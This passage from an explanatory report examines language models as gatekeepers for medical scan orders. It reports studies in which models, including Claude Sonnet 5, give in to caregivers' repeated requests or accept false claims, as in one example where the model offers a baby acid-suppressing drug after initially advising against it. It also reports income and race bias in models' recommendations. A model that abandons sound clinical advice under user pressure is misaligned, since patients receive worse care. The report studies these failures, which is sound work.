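| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Judged only on their first answers, most of these models would have looked safe. For every model, failures increased most on the second turn, after a single follow-up from the user. Claude Sonnet 5 had failed in 7.1% of cases after its first answer and in 42.0% after its second. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who spat up often. Claude first advised against it, but when the parent repeated the request without reporting any new symptom, Claude offered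 a two-week trial of the drug while still explaining why it probably wouldn't work.

The size of the effect is uncertain because another language model judged the answers. Two medical trainees read 60 of the conversations. In the matched part of that sample, the user's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points by one trainee's judgments, 16.7 by the other's and 46.7 by the model's. If the trainees were right, the true effect could be less than half the size shown in the table, though still substantial.

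The two experiments also got different results with Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to Peng's patients, but Claude Sonnet 5 often gave in to Mishra's caregivers. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because only Peng and colleagues put the guideline in the model's instructions. Mishra's judge also counted any clinically inadequate plan as a failure, while Peng's counted only agreement to the requested treatment. A hospital would have to test the exact model, instructions and kind of request it intended to use.

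Better instructions help somewhat. Mishra and colleagues told three models to put the patient's care ahead of the caregiver's preference and to explain why a request was inappropriate. In the children's cases, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate fell from 64.8% to 48.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 37.3% to 34.5%, which could be chance. Some models seem to need less help. In the older-adult cases, Muse Spark 1.3 was only about 6 percentage points more likely to fail when a caregiver wanted the worse option. Models can therefore hold firm against a caregiver's preference, but medical knowledge alone doesn't ensure that they will.

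### False and exaggerated details

Users can also get their way by giving a model false information. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests based on false statements about equivalent drugs. The models knew enough to recognize the requests as illogical but complied with up to 100% of them. Better instructions and further training raised the refusal rate to nearly 100%.

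*When helpfulness backfires*, the journal version of the study, argues that models that accept obvious falsehoods are probably even worse at resisting subtle ones. That seems right, but the remedy may not carry over to scan requests. A model can check a claim about two drugs against what it learned in training, but it can't check a doctor's description of a patient's headache that way. If a doctor enters an ordinary headache as a "thunderclap headache", a model that approves the scan has applied the criterion correctly to false information, and it would get full marks on the accuracy tests described above.

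No published experiment seems to have measured how often exaggerated symptoms lead a language model to approve a scan. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with claims that the models could not verify. Peng's simulated patients succeeded 39.3% of the time when they cited purported research, about as often as when they used other kinds of pressure. In Mishra's cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 33.9% to 65.2% when the caregiver also described the better care as hard to manage. The caregiver's claim may be true, and a good doctor would take it seriously, so a rule that models should ignore it would harm some families.

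Like ordinary software, a language model with access to the patient's record could catch a false laboratory result, but not a false symptom if nobody had written the history yet. Clinicians in the Medicare demonstration wanted reasons, not just a label. A language model can supply them, but a clinician who reads a good explanation of a refusal also learns which fact would have changed the answer. In the earlier model of misreporting, this makes it easier to find a false reason that works.

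### Patients who differ only in background

Rationing should also treat similar cases alike. The older software had little opportunity to treat them differently when scoring requests, because at Aurora it received only the requested scan, the reason for it, and the patient's age and sex. A language model given the whole record also receives the patient's race, address, job and insurance.

Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background. The models recommended CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the pattern appeared in all nine models. With more than 1.7 million answers in the study, even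 a tiny difference could be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the income gap was large.

The result also doesn't show who received the wrong care. Poorer patients got better advice if the extra scans for richer patients were unnecessary, but they lost out if those scans were useful. Finding out which happened would require comparing each answer with the care the patient needed. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does something similar for children in emergency departments, by separately counting the cases a model rated too urgent and those it rated not urgent enough.

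The direction of bias varies between studies. The models in Omar's study sent Black patients to urgent care and invasive procedures more often than the comparison group, whereas an earlier study cited in *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that models recommended better treatment for white patients than for Black patients with the same condition. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a correction developed for one model and task will work for another.

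Deleting race and income from the record is not enough to prevent bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, cites work by Zhang showing that other details in the notes can trigger the same bias even without the explicit labels. Systems older than language models have had this problem too. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used program for allocating care underestimated the needs of Black patients even though it used no information about race.

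A second reviewer might catch biased decisions, which is partly why payers promise human review of AI denials. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), a simulation of patients competing for scarce hospital beds, points out that a reviewer could also create false confidence if they tend to follow the original decision or have time to check only a few cases.

In the method Yao and colleagues used to match cases to the criteria, the model only chooses the topic and a fixed table supplies the scans. This would limit the effect of a patient's income, which could change the result only by changing the topic. It should also limit sycophancy, since a user's arguments cannot change the table. But it would bring back the main weaknesses of the older software, which are missing criteria and the temptation to describe the patient as a case that scores well.

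### From a written case to a changed order

Evidence from clinical use of AI in scan ordering comes from the older tools, and most of it concerns how many orders received a score. *Impact of Predictive Text Clinical Decision Support on Imaging Order Entry* (2023) also counted changed orders. In the academic emergency department it studied, the tool that suggested reasons cut the share of orders without a score from 81% to 45%. Over six months the software showed alerts on 522 of 17,355 orders. Clinicians chose a different scan after 18 of those alerts, which is 3.4% of the alerts and about one in a thousand orders. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each alert, or almost 12 minutes per changed order, compared with 38 minutes at the University of Washington.

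The closest thing to a trial of language models as gatekeepers is a simulation by Yao and colleagues. They asked 23 medical students and 7 resident physicians to choose a scan, or none, for 50 written cases, at about one a minute. Claude's recommendation appeared on a random half of each person's cases. Accuracy was 15.8% without the recommendations and 25.0% with them. The numbers of unnecessary and missed scans did not change significantly.

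These participants had no anxious patient to satisfy and no lawsuit to fear, and the most accurate half earned an extra $10. Yet the recommendations raised their agreement with the model by only about 14 percentage points. Working doctors who have already decided on a scan will probably be influenced less.

The Medicare demonstration's figures give a rough idea of what better reading could achieve. Suppose a model can rate all of 1,000 orders, 72 of them inappropriate, as in the earlier calculation for full coverage. Suppose also that it spots 81% of the inappropriate orders, to borrow Pambudi and Menolascina's best score, and that clinicians respond as they did in the demonstration.

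| Scenario | Inappropriate orders spotted | Orders changed or cancelled | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rating, same response from clinicians | 72 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Model spots 81%, same response | 58 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Model spots 81%, clinicians respond twice as often | 58 | 8.5 | 3.1 |

Making the model perfect would prevent about one more scan in every 3,000 orders, while doubling the clinicians' response would prevent about five more. The model's mistakes would also affect the other 928 orders. If it misjudged 19% of them and half of those mistakes produced an alert, clinicians would see 88 mistaken alerts alongside the 58 correct ones, and their response would probably get worse.

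Disagreement between models and doctors could add to the burden. On Yao's 117 emergency patients, the scans chosen by Claude and Llama overlapped by 65.5% on a scale where 100% means identical choices, but each model's overlap with the doctors was about 10%. An alert that appeared whenever the model preferred a different scan would interrupt most orders. Hospitals could show alerts only when the model was confident and the evidence strong, as the Brigham did for lung clots, but then most orders would again go through without advice.

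Conversation might still make advice more persuasive than an alert that clinicians close after two seconds. A model could ask about the patient, suggest physical therapy instead of a scan, or help the doctor explain the decision. At Yale, doctors took advice from radiologists more often than from software. None of the experiments here tested whether conversation with a model persuades working clinicians. Such a test would need to randomize clinicians, as Aurora did, and count scans from bills or completed examinations, because a log of the model's recommendations doesn't record what the doctor did next.
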